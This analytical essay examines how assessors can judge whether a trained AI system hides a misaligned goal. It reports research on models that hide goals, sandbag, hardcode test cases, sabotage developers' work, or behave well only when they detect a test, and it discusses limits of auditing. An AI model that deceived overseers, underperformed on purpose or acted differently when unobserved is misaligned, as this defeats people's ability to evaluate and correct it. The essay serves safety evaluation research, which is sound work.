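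*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also describes a way to train several models that fit the same data but behave differently elsewhere, while keeping them in line with the patterns of realistic data. It uses the method partly as a diagnostic. If the search finds two such models, a good fit to the data can't show which solution another network has learned.

These methods train new models rather than examine an existing one, so an assessor would use them to find cases on which the heads disagree, then run the system under assessment on those cases. But the heads learn to disagree only on the unlabelled examples they are given. If those examples include no cows in deserts, training does not push the heads to separate the animal from the background, and agreement between them is then only weak evidence that no rival exists.

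Classifiers also don't pursue goals over many steps. The modified CoinRun agent of 2023 went some way towards testing the approach on a system that does, since it learned from the test levels much as Lee and colleagues' heads learn from unlabelled pictures. Doing the same with a large language model would be much harder. Training several versions is expensive, and two versions can word their answers differently in many ways that have nothing to do with their goals. A useful measure of disagreement would have to ignore the wording and compare what the versions do, such as whether they delete a file.

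## Allowing for rivals nobody has listed

In the maze with numbers, the test that counted against "something red" and "the nearest object" also raised the probability of the unlisted rivals from 10% to 14%. If the assessor had left those rivals out of the table, "reach a door" would have had a probability of 94% instead of 81%.

More tests of the listed rivals may not help. Suppose the assessor refutes all of them, and the unlisted rivals predict every result as well as the base objective does. "Reach a door" and the unlisted rivals started at 0.30 and 0.10. They keep that ratio and now share all the probability, so "reach a door" can't rise above 75%. More generally, let $h$ be the prior probability of the base objective and $u$ that of the unlisted rivals, and let $\lambda$ be how probable the results are under the unlisted rivals divided by how probable they are under the base objective.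 Then:

$$P(\text{base objective}\mid\text{all listed rivals refuted})=\frac{h}{h+\lambda u}$$

Elimination establishes the base objective only if $u$ is zero, meaning the list was complete. Otherwise the assessor needs a reason to think $u$ is small, or evidence that makes $\lambda$ small.

### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem for inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, points out that people can only choose between the explanations they have come up with. To conclude that the best of these is true, they must also assume that the truth is among them, because otherwise they may have picked the best of several false explanations.

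Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that the history of science gives reason to doubt this premise. Scientists have repeatedly eliminated every theory they could think of except one, and later found another that fitted the same evidence. Nobody in 1800 could have listed general relativity as a rival to Newton's theory of gravity. Stanford concluded, as *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* summarises it, that the best theories in fundamental areas of science very likely have unconceived alternatives that are at least as plausible on present evidence.

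Stanford accepts that elimination usually works in everyday life, where people can think of the relevant possibilities. A mechanic, for example, has a good list of reasons a car might not start. An assessor of a trained system seems to be in a worse position. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack did not include the motive that METR later thought most likely. OpenAI and METR both had an obvious failure and pages of written reasoning to work from, and someone assessing a system with a clean record may have neither.

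In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén divides the replies to van Fraassen into those that consider the objection mistaken and those that accept that the rule of inference needs rewriting. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, rewrites the rule so that people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which means the inference must come fairly late in an inquiry. This is good advice for an assessor, but it leaves open what could justify a belief that the list of the system's possible goals is nearly complete.

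### When people search for alternatives and find none

One possible justification is that people have looked hard for other explanations and failed to find any. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when such a failure confirms a theory. They reason that although nobody knows how many acceptable alternatives a theory has, a search is more likely to fail if there are few. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few, which makes the theory more likely to be right.

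A failed search for missing rivals strengthens the argument more if the search was likely to find them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the list is missing a serious rival. A new team spends a month looking for one and finds nothing. If the team would have found a missing rival 60% of the time, the chance that one is missing drops to 29%. If it would have found one only 5% of the time, the chance drops only to 49%.

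Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out that the original defence of the argument assumed that the number of alternatives is independent of the scientific problem's complexity, and proves a more general theorem. The independence assumption looks doubtful for trained systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argued that complex environments offer more proxies. Complex environments presumably also make any one proxy harder to spot. A search that finds no rivals is therefore weakest as evidence for systems trained in complex environments, which are also the systems that most need such a search.

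Other critics doubt that the argument achieves much even in science. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that it can persuade only people who already accept that theories can gain support without new observations. Tushar Menon argues that it makes a significant difference only if one picks implausible priors for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful research field. Assessing the goals of neural networks is not yet such a field, but its researchers, unlike physicists, can deliberately hide a goal in a system and see whether a search finds it.

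### Ruling out goals by class

An assessor can also divide all possible goals into classes and test the classes. For example, every goal the maze agent might have either depends on colour or does not. Suppose the assessor runs the agent through many mazes twice, repainting every object at random in between, and it takes the same route both times in every maze. That counts against all the goals that depend on colour, including strange ones nobody would have listed, such as avoiding green unless something purple is nearby.

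The assessor now needs a complete list of features instead of a complete list of goals, which is far shorter. If a situation has $k$ features that are each present or absent, there are $2^k$ kinds of situation. A goal may treat each kind as worth seeking or not, so there are $2^{2^k}$ possible goals. With five features, there are over four billion possible goals, and the assessor can distinguish them all by testing all 32 kinds of situation.

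With 30 features there are over a billion kinds of situation, so the tester has to sample them and will probably miss a goal that departs from the base objective only in some rare combination of features. The tester may also overlook a feature altogether. Randomising whole scenes helps a little, because it tends to vary some features nobody has named, much as random assignment in a drug trial tends to balance differences between patients that nobody measured.

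### Estimating how much is missing

Ecologists who want to know how many species they have missed face a similar problem, and a standard tool for it is an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that also carries Alan Turing's name. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared in a sample:

$$\text{estimated missing mass}=\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

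This works because, if we remove one case from the sample, its type will be missing from the remaining cases only if that type occurred once. The share of such cases therefore estimates how often a new case would be of a type not yet seen.

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 tests and sees nine types of failure, five of them only once. The estimated chance that the next case produces a new type of failure is 5/20,000, or one in 4,000. At 100 million uses a day, that would be 25,000 failures a day of types the developer has never seen. Even after fixing all nine known types, the developer would have no grounds for calling the system free of failures.

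The estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases, and there could easily have been two or nine. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error over all distributions at about $0.61/n$ for $n$ cases. For 20,000 cases, that is a root-mean-square error of about 0.0055, which is 22 times the developer's estimate. The error is likely to be much smaller if failures are rare, but their rarity is an assumption about the system. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without some such assumption, no method is guaranteed to have a small error relative to the missing mass, even with unlimited data.

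The tester also has to decide what counts as a type. A tester who files all five rare failures under "misread the request" will get an estimate of zero. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent draws from a single distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains.

After a clean record, the estimate is also zero, which is too optimistic, since the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of about one in 6,700. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species and asks what risk remains when testers have found no vulnerability. One answer is to count something more common than failures, such as newly executed code. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) uses the chance that the next test runs code no earlier test has run as an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a bug.

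An assessor of an AI agent could count patterns of action in the same way. If 300 patterns occurred exactly once in 20,000 clean tests (again invented numbers), about 1.5% of new cases should contain an unfamiliar pattern. This caps the rate of new failures only if every new failure involves an unfamiliar pattern. An agent can also fail while following a familiar one, for example by deleting the wrong file with a command it has used properly many times.

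The Good-Turing estimate is about types of behaviour, not the goals that cause them. One wrong goal might cause 20 types of failure, while another might add nothing to the estimate because it only affects behaviour in situations the testers never sample.

### Hiding a goal and seeing who finds it

An auditing game measures more directly how well assessors can think of the right rival. A red team trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and auditors try to identify it.

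Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game at Anthropic in 2025. They gave a model the goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained it to hide this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the goal.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, describes AI agents that played it repeatedly. They could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data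 and examining the model's internal activity were crucial to success, but an outside auditor may not be allowed to do either. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so these figures may overstate their ability. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes another way to find clues in this kind of game, which is to compare a model's output probabilities before and after the extra training. The comparison brought up words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the flaws.

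*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models not to confess. They gave an AI investigator 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and ten guesses per attempt.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised that to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped with some models but never matched the best tools of this kind.

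How the red team planted the behaviour mattered at least as much. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned it from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

Many of the failures look like bad lots, where the correct hypothesis was not among those considered. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A tool that read the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

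These auditors knew there was something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game that included benign models. The red team produced two models that sandbagged, or hid their true abilities in tests, and three benign models with distracting quirks such as overusing double negatives. The auditors in this game spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying out prompts and probing the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. They flagged all three benign models and one sandbagger, and cleared the other sandbagger.

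After 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two out of five right, while guessing would have averaged two and a half. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had much better results with an easier target. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to escape detection, and added two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two, but only in individual transcripts among about 2,100, and the researcher found it by reading those with the worst scores.

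### What it means when an auditor finds nothing

Suppose an auditor would detect a hidden goal with probability $d$ if there were one, and would raise a false alarm with probability $f$ if there were not. If the auditor finds nothing:

$$\text{odds of a hidden goal after the audit}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The following table assumes an invented prior probability of 20% and no false alarms.

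| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | *AuditBench*, hardest group of models, average over tools | 16% |
| 35.5% | *AuditBench*, chat only | 14% |
| 58.0% | *AuditBench*, best tool | 10% |
| 86.6% | *AuditBench*, best tool on the easiest group | 3% |
| 95% | Invented | 1% |

Even the best tool only roughly halves the probability. The *AuditBench* rates are also too high for this purpose, because the investigator always had to submit ten guesses and got credit if any was right, whereas an auditor who has to say yes or no must also recognise which guess is right.

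False alarms make a clean result less reassuring because fewer innocent models get one. If the auditor with the best tool also flagged 30% of innocent models, the probability after a clean audit would be 13% rather than 10%. Every *AuditBench* model has a planted behaviour, so we can't estimate the false-alarm rate $f$ from the benchmark's success rates, but other results suggest that it isn't negligible. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary Llama model with no planted goal gave false confessions on four of 22 yes-or-no questions, including a claim to have a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues found that altering a model's internal activity to make it more honest often made it confess to misalignment it did not have. With that tool, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

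Repeating an audit helps less than one might expect, because it tends to miss the same goals each time. Using chat alone, the *AuditBench* investigator detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. In an extreme hypothetical case, an auditor always finds half of all hidden goals and never finds the other half. One clean audit then lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to 11%, and a thousand more audits leave it at 11%. An auditor with different methods would help more than repeating the audit with the same one.

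### Are planted goals easier to find?

To use a detection rate from an auditing game, an assessor has to assume that goals from ordinary training are about as easy to find as planted ones. Some evidence suggests that planted goals are easier to find. Red teams usually plant them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this changes a model's internal activity even on the first few words of unrelated text, in a way that reveals the subject of the examples. An AI investigator that could see these changes was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A goal that emerged gradually from a large, varied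 training set might leave no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, so red teams can make their games more realistic.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that careless fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities, and that damaged models can be harder to audit. One set of models, trained to decide on car purchases by a hidden rule, had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked. In two older collections of models, one of the tools for reading internal activity worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch than theirs, because it may reason about its strategy in writing, or harder, because it may adapt to the auditors.

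A good control would help with some of this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five misaligned models with a twin trained on the same user prompts but with aligned answers. An auditor who only detects traces of fine-tuning should flag both twins, and the flags on the aligned twins give a false alarm rate.

No control can correct for the way red teams choose what to plant. They can only plant goals that somebody has thought of, and the auditors mostly come from the same small field and have read the same papers. Even a planted goal that the auditors haven't listed is therefore probably easier to guess than a rival nobody has listed. An assessor should use a lower detection rate for unlisted rivals than the games suggest, although nobody knows how much lower. If the right rate were half of the best tool's 58%, a clean audit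 would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to only 15%.

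## Rivals that agree with every test: Goodman's riddle applied to learned goals

Better auditors would find more hidden goals, but no auditor could rule out every rival goal just by watching how the system behaves in tests. The goals that would remain are the conditional rivals, such as deceptive alignment. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about emeralds in the mid-twentieth century.

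### Green emeralds and grue ones

Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Most people would conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman showed that this conclusion can't be justified just by saying that each green emerald is an instance of the generalisation and so supports it. He invented the word "grue". In Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction*, an object is grue if someone observes it before a specific future time and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that time and it is blue.

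Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so each is an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second generalisation implies that any emerald first observed after the chosen time will be blue, which nobody believes.

Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if, like "green", its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. The riddle is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. An obvious answer is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out Goodman's reply, which uses a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before that time and green if not. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue if observed before the time and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" would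 be the one that mentions a time.

Scorzato reports that after 70 years no solution to Goodman's riddle is widely accepted. In his more everyday version of the problem, a scientist can reconcile almost any theory with the data by supposing that the equipment malfunctioned whenever the two disagreed, and nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of such suppositions. Scientists mostly ignore them, and do well enough, without being able to state the rule they are following.

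### A grue-like goal

The counterpart for a trained system is easy to build. Let $B$ be the base objective, $K$ any other goal, and $T$ the set of conditions tested so far. Then define a conditional goal $C$:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}B(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } T\\ K(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the maze, $C$ might be "reach a door in mazes like the ones tested so far, and reach something red in all others". The maze with the blue door and the red ball refuted "reach something red", but it doesn't refute this goal, because that maze is now one of the tested ones. If the assessor tries a new kind of maze and the agent behaves well there, that result refutes this $C$. But another conditional goal, which departs from the base objective only in kinds of maze that are still untested, fits all the results.

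Most goals of this kind are as implausible as grue emeralds, but some are worth taking seriously because an AI system's behaviour can depend on information about its situation. A trained system takes in a great deal of this information, including the date, the tools it controls and the wording of its instructions. An emerald can't register whether anyone has looked at it, so its colour can't depend on that. Deceptive alignment would also explain why a system's behaviour might change. A system that performs well to avoid modification loses that reason once it thinks modification is no longer likely.

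### A ceiling on what testing can show

On a Bayesian treatment, as Dagher, in *A Phenomenological Approach to the Bayesian Grue Problem*, puts it, Goodman's riddle reduces to a question of how to assign probabilities. The same is true of goals. Let $h$ be the prior probability that the system is robustly aligned, and let $c$ be the prior probability of all the conditional rivals that agree with the base objective in every test the assessor is going to run. Robust alignment and these rivals predict the same results, so the formula for unlisted rivals applies with $\lambda$ equal to 1, and it sets a ceiling:

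$$P(\text{robustly aligned}\mid\text{every test passed})\ \le\ \frac{h}{h+c}$$

With invented values of 0.3 for $h$ and 0.02 for $c$, the ceiling is 0.3/0.32, or about 0.94. Once an assessor reaches it, even a million more tests of the same kind won't raise the probability further. By then the conditional rivals will have risen from 2% to about 6%, much as the unlisted rivals did in the maze with numbers.

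An unlisted rival is a problem because nobody has thought of it, but a conditional rival remains a problem even after someone has. An assessor can write "behaves well until it controls a power grid" at the top of the list and still have no test for it.

The ceiling is useful for checking other people's confidence. Suppose a developer claims, based on such tests alone, to be 99.9% sure that a system is robustly aligned. To be consistent, the developer must have thought before any testing that robust alignment was about 1,000 times as likely as all the agreeing rivals put together. An assessor should ask what else justifies that ratio, because the test results can't justify it.

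### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem as a theorem about identifiability. A hypothesis is identifiable if no other hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations. In the paper's setting, each hypothesis $\theta$ about what drives a system fixes a policy, which gives the probability of each action $a$ given the interaction so far and a signal $z$. The signal is anything the system can observe that correlates with the test, such as a telltale prompt format.

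The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in a finite set of possible interactions.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some whose policies depend on the signal.
3. There are two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, whose policies coincide in all the interactions the evaluator can see and diverge in others.

It follows that no behavioural test of this kind can tell $\theta$ from $\theta'$. The proof writes out the probability that the evaluator observes a particular interaction $\tau$, made up of inputs $o_i$ and actions $a_i$, under the test regime $E$:

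$$P_\theta(\tau)=\int P(z\mid E)\prod_i P(o_i\mid\tau_{i-1})\,\pi_\theta(a_i\mid\tau_{i-1},o_i,z)\,dz$$

The first factor describes which signals the test gives off, and the second describes how the evaluator chooses inputs. Only the last factor, the policy, depends on the hypothesis, and the third assumption makes it the same for $\theta$ and $\theta'$ wherever the evaluator can observe it, so the whole expression is the same for both. Any data set the evaluator collects consists of such interactions or summaries of them, so every possible result has the same probability under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

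### A bridge over lava

To illustrate the theorem, Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a 10-by-10 grid with deadly lava. In the test layouts, the bridge over the lava always had blue guardrails. In the layouts representing real use, the bridge had these guardrails only half the time, and the lava was just as deadly. One agent avoided lava everywhere. The other aimed to take as few steps as possible, but took the safe path when it saw plenty of guardrails. Otherwise it took a risky shortcut.

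| Agent | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava only when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs, so the dangerous agent failed eight times in tests and the other agent failed nine times.

These numbers follow from how Santos-Grueiro programmed the agents, so they illustrate the theorem but aren't evidence about trained systems. They also show how much the choice of test matters. Guardrails were missing in about half the layouts in use, so the second agent must have failed in roughly 97% of those. A single test without guardrails would almost certainly have exposed it, but 100,000 tests with guardrails did not. An assessor who had compared the test layouts with the real ones would have noticed that half of real use had no counterpart in the tests. From the earlier bound for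 untested use, the assessor would have known that the failure rate could be as high as 50%.

### A language model with two modes

Santos-Grueiro then built a real example from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. He trained it to answer with one of two harmless labels, "refuse" when its instructions announced a test and "comply" when they announced real use. It picked the right label for every request it had not seen before, as long as the announcement used the original wording. Someone who saw only its answers under the test announcement could not have known that it had also learned to answer "comply".

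He also reworded the announcements while keeping their meaning, and the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. He interprets this as a change in which policy the model selected in about 84% of cases, but the breakdown doesn't support that. Rewording mostly broke the output format, since 1,920 of the 2,421 failures were invalid outputs that contained neither label. In the 960 cases with a valid label, the model answered "refuse" 959 times, whichever kind of announcement it had received.

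| Reworded announcement | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model entered its second mode only when given a particular wording, nearly word for word. A tester who didn't know the wording would have had very little chance of triggering the mode, but it would also seldom come up by accident in real use. A switch that responded to the meaning of the situation would be more dangerous, but this model did not have one.

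### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its third assumption, that some rival matches the system's behaviour in every test and differs elsewhere. Once we grant that, the conclusion is that evidence on which two hypotheses agree can't distinguish them, which nobody would dispute. The first two assumptions don't enter the calculation directly, but they make the third believable, since a finite test leaves some interactions out and a flexible enough system can treat those differently.

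The theorem also doesn't depend on the system noticing tests. If all the test mazes have red doors, the agent that seeks red things satisfies the third assumption even if it has no concept of a test. The assessor can expose this agent by widening the range of test mazes until the goals lead to different behaviour in one of them. That remedy may fail with a system that recognises the mazes as tests, because each new maze may only add another case in which it behaves well.

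Santos-Grueiro describes his result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility result, and allows that an assessor might be able to identify policies if systems could represent only very simple ones. His language model shows that a current network can represent a conditional policy. But he trained it specifically to switch between modes, so it provides little evidence about how often training that doesn't reward switching would produce such a policy.

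Someone judging a safety claim therefore still needs to know how large $c$ is, because the theorem guarantees only that at least one rival agrees with every test. Rivals with a combined prior probability of one in a million hardly matter for most decisions, but if that probability is one in three, no amount of ordinary testing can make the system trustworthy.

### How much can behaviour differ between tests and use?

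A system can behave differently in tests only if it has some information about whether it is in one. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound. Let $I$ be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the observations reveal about testing. The system's actions can depend on the test only through its observations, so the actions can't carry more of this information than the observations do. A standard inequality then limits how far apart the two patterns of behaviour can be. If tests and real use are equally common:

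$$V\ \le\ \sqrt{2I}$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of action. The information is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. The result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If the observations carry 0.02 nats, $V$ is at most 0.2, so a failure that happens 1% of the time in tests could happen up to 21% of the time in use.

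In the lava simulation, guardrails were present in every test but only half the time in use. Treated as a yes-or-no cue, they give the agent about 0.22 nats of information about whether it is being tested, so the bound allows a difference of up to 66 percentage points between tests and use. The conditional agent's actual difference was 48 points.

These amounts are easier to picture as a hint, right in a fixed share of cases, about whether the system is being tested. The next table converts each amount into that share, assuming the hint is equally reliable in tests and in use.

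| How often the hint is right | Information in nats | Largest difference the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | 0.0000005 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 55% | 0.005 | 10 percentage points |
| 60% | 0.02 | 20 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.19 | 62 percentage points |
| 99% | 0.64 | No limit |

The bound holds for every possible goal, including conditional goals and goals nobody has listed. If testers could make their tests nearly indistinguishable from real use, a good record would carry over whatever the system was pursuing, and an assessor would not need to eliminate any particular rival. This is about as close as behavioural testing gets to support that doesn't depend on a list of rivals.

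This standard is very demanding, though. To guarantee that a failure absent from tests happens in fewer than one in 1,000 cases of use, the system must recognise a test barely better than a coin toss would, as in the first row. For one in a million, the information would have to be a million times smaller still. Testers also can't easily measure $I$, because even if a classifier can't separate test inputs from real ones, the system may notice something the classifier missed.

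Testers can get close to the standard for routine work by using copies of real requests, but not for a situation that has not yet arisen, such as an AI system's first real chance to take over something important. So the bound supports only a claim about the failure rate in ordinary use, which falls well short of robust alignment.

A large $I$ also does not prove bad behaviour, because an aligned system that knows it is in a test will behave as it would outside one.

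### Do today's models know when they are in a test?

Under Santos-Grueiro's broad definition, a system has evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on anything correlated with the test, whether or not the system understands that it is being tested. This includes both a model whose behaviour is disrupted by an unfamiliar prompt format and a model that plans around its examiners. The two can look the same within the tests, but they need different fixes, because more varied training might well correct the first and teach the second to hide better.

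There is evidence of the more worrying kind in models from 2025. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues as finding that AI systems recognise when they are being tested and act innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail. MIRI is among the organisations most pessimistic about controlling AI, and its one-sentence summary gives no rates. If the summary is accurate, the behaviour exists, but an assessor estimating $c$, or the size of the gap between tests and use, would also need to know how often it happens and how much it changes the results.

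In a more recent example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents knew that a benchmark was scoring them, and on METR's reading this made them behave worse rather than better. The large drop that OpenAI reported under product conditions fits the same pattern, although those conditions differed from the test in several ways. A system that recognises a test may try to pass it by any means, and its test record will then overstate how dangerous it is in ordinary use.

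Researchers have also deliberately built models that pass standard tests but misbehave under some other condition. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, that condition is a single benign update.

An assessor reading any measurement of evaluation awareness should separate a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to act on that recognition. To measure the ability, a tester can show the model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and ask which are which. Suppose it gets 80% right (an invented figure). By the table, the bound would then allow a difference in behaviour of about 62 percentage points, but the result wouldn't show that the model uses its ability to behave differently.

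To measure this tendency, the tester has to run the same tasks with and without the signs of testing and compare the behaviour. This is hard to do cleanly, because the tester has to know what the signs are, and removing them can introduce new ones. It is easier to count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing so, or voice the suspicion without changing its behaviour. Experiments that alter a model's internal representation of being tested avoid some of these problems.

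### Arvan's argument that alignment can't be established

Arvan (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from Goodman's riddle. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, he argues that AI safety researchers are attempting the impossible. A language model can face an unlimited number of prompts and situations, so it might have learned any of infinitely many functions. Researchers can observe it in only a tiny fraction of those situations, so infinitely many misaligned goals will always fit what they observe. He thinks this applies to studies of a model's inner workings as much as to behavioural tests.

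Arvan compares two functions a model might learn: telling humans the truth, and telling humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lying. Both fit all the data up to that date, so in his view no research could show which one the model had learned until it was too late.

The date has since passed without any AI system gaining power over humanity, so a model that had learned exactly the second function would presumably now tell the truth forever. This doesn't answer the argument, because anyone can substitute a later date. But the example combines two very different conditions, a date and an opportunity. We can test what a model does after a given date by waiting, but the only way to test what it would do with power over humanity is to give it that power.

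One common reply is that the argument proves too much. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with the example of gravity. All the evidence so far fits infinitely many theories in which gravity stops in 2027, 2028 or some later year, as well as the one in which it never stops, yet nobody worries that it will stop. The person who raised the example still sided with the pessimists, arguing that we can safely prefer simple explanations of nature but not of language models, because training can have complex unintended effects. This seems to be the real disagreement, in which case the dispute is about what training tends to produce rather than the infinite number of alternatives.

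It is also beside the point mathematically, because infinitely many rivals can share a small total probability. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model has a 1% chance of having a goal that departs from the base objective in its first year of use, a 0.5% chance of one that departs in the second year, 0.25% in the third, and so on for ever. There are infinitely many such goals, but their probabilities add up to only 2%. After five years of good behaviour, the goals not yet ruled out are those with a combined prior probability of about 0.06%. With a prior of 0.3 for robust alignment, the ceiling will have risen from 0.94 to 0.998.

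So time gradually rules out rivals that depend on dates, but not those that depend on an opportunity the model hasn't had. Arvan makes a strong point here: no safety test has explored how a language model behaves with real control over critical infrastructure, because no model has had it. Researchers can simulate such control and hope that the result carries over. By the bound above, the strength of a clean result is limited by how convincing the simulation is.

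A commenter in the same discussion objected that engineers have tools besides testing. A computer chip that divides numbers has more possible combinations of inputs than anyone could test in a lifetime, so by the pessimists' reasoning nobody could be sure that one works. In 1994 a flaw in the Pentium's divider led to a recall that cost Intel $475 million. Intel then turned to formal verification, which checks a design by mathematical proof, and according to the commenter it went the next 30 years without another major recall over a design error. The programming language Rust likewise rules out a whole class of memory errors by checking a program's text before it runs.

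These examples refute the general claim that nobody can establish how a system will behave in untested cases, but they don't show that anyone can do it for a neural network. Engineers designed the divider and could write down exactly what it was supposed to do. The commenter conceded that a reliable method for very capable AI would be much harder to develop than one for memory errors.

Another participant accepted that permanent alignment is impossible, because anything that can go wrong eventually will, but thought the failure might take far longer than the universe has left. This doesn't address Arvan's argument, which is about whether we can know what a system has learned and would apply even if the system's goal never changed.

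Arvan's remedy is also hard to reconcile with his argument. He thinks we can get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI the way we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But a model that responds to deterrence today might have learned to respond to it only until some later date, and by his standard no evidence could rule that out. If he considers deterrence a reasonable bet because of our experience with people, he is accepting inductions that he rejects elsewhere.

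We do infer people's character from their past conduct. If a colleague has been honest for twenty years, the evidence is also consistent with their being honest only until the first of next month. We give that possibility almost no weight because we know a good deal about how people become honest, and the process doesn't produce honesty that ends on a set date. It does produce some people who are honest only when someone might be checking. Whether a trained network is more like them or like a reliably honest person depends on how training shapes goals, and a clean test record can't settle that.

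## Whether training favours ordinary goals over conditional ones

An assessor who thinks a system is unlikely to have conditional goals needs a reason that doesn't come from testing. People easily dismiss the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue" (green if examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue), and philosophers have offered several explanations of why they are right to. But these explanations mostly concern how people generalise, and a trained network may generalise differently.

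### Philosophers' answers, tried on goals

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. According to Buckner (2020), *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Goodman concluded that the only reason to favour "green" is its established place in how we classify things, which may be a historical accident. "Help the user" is an entrenched way to describe a goal, and a language model that learns from human writing may well pick it up. But "behave well while someone is watching" is entrenched too, since people have been writing about hypocrites for thousands of years.

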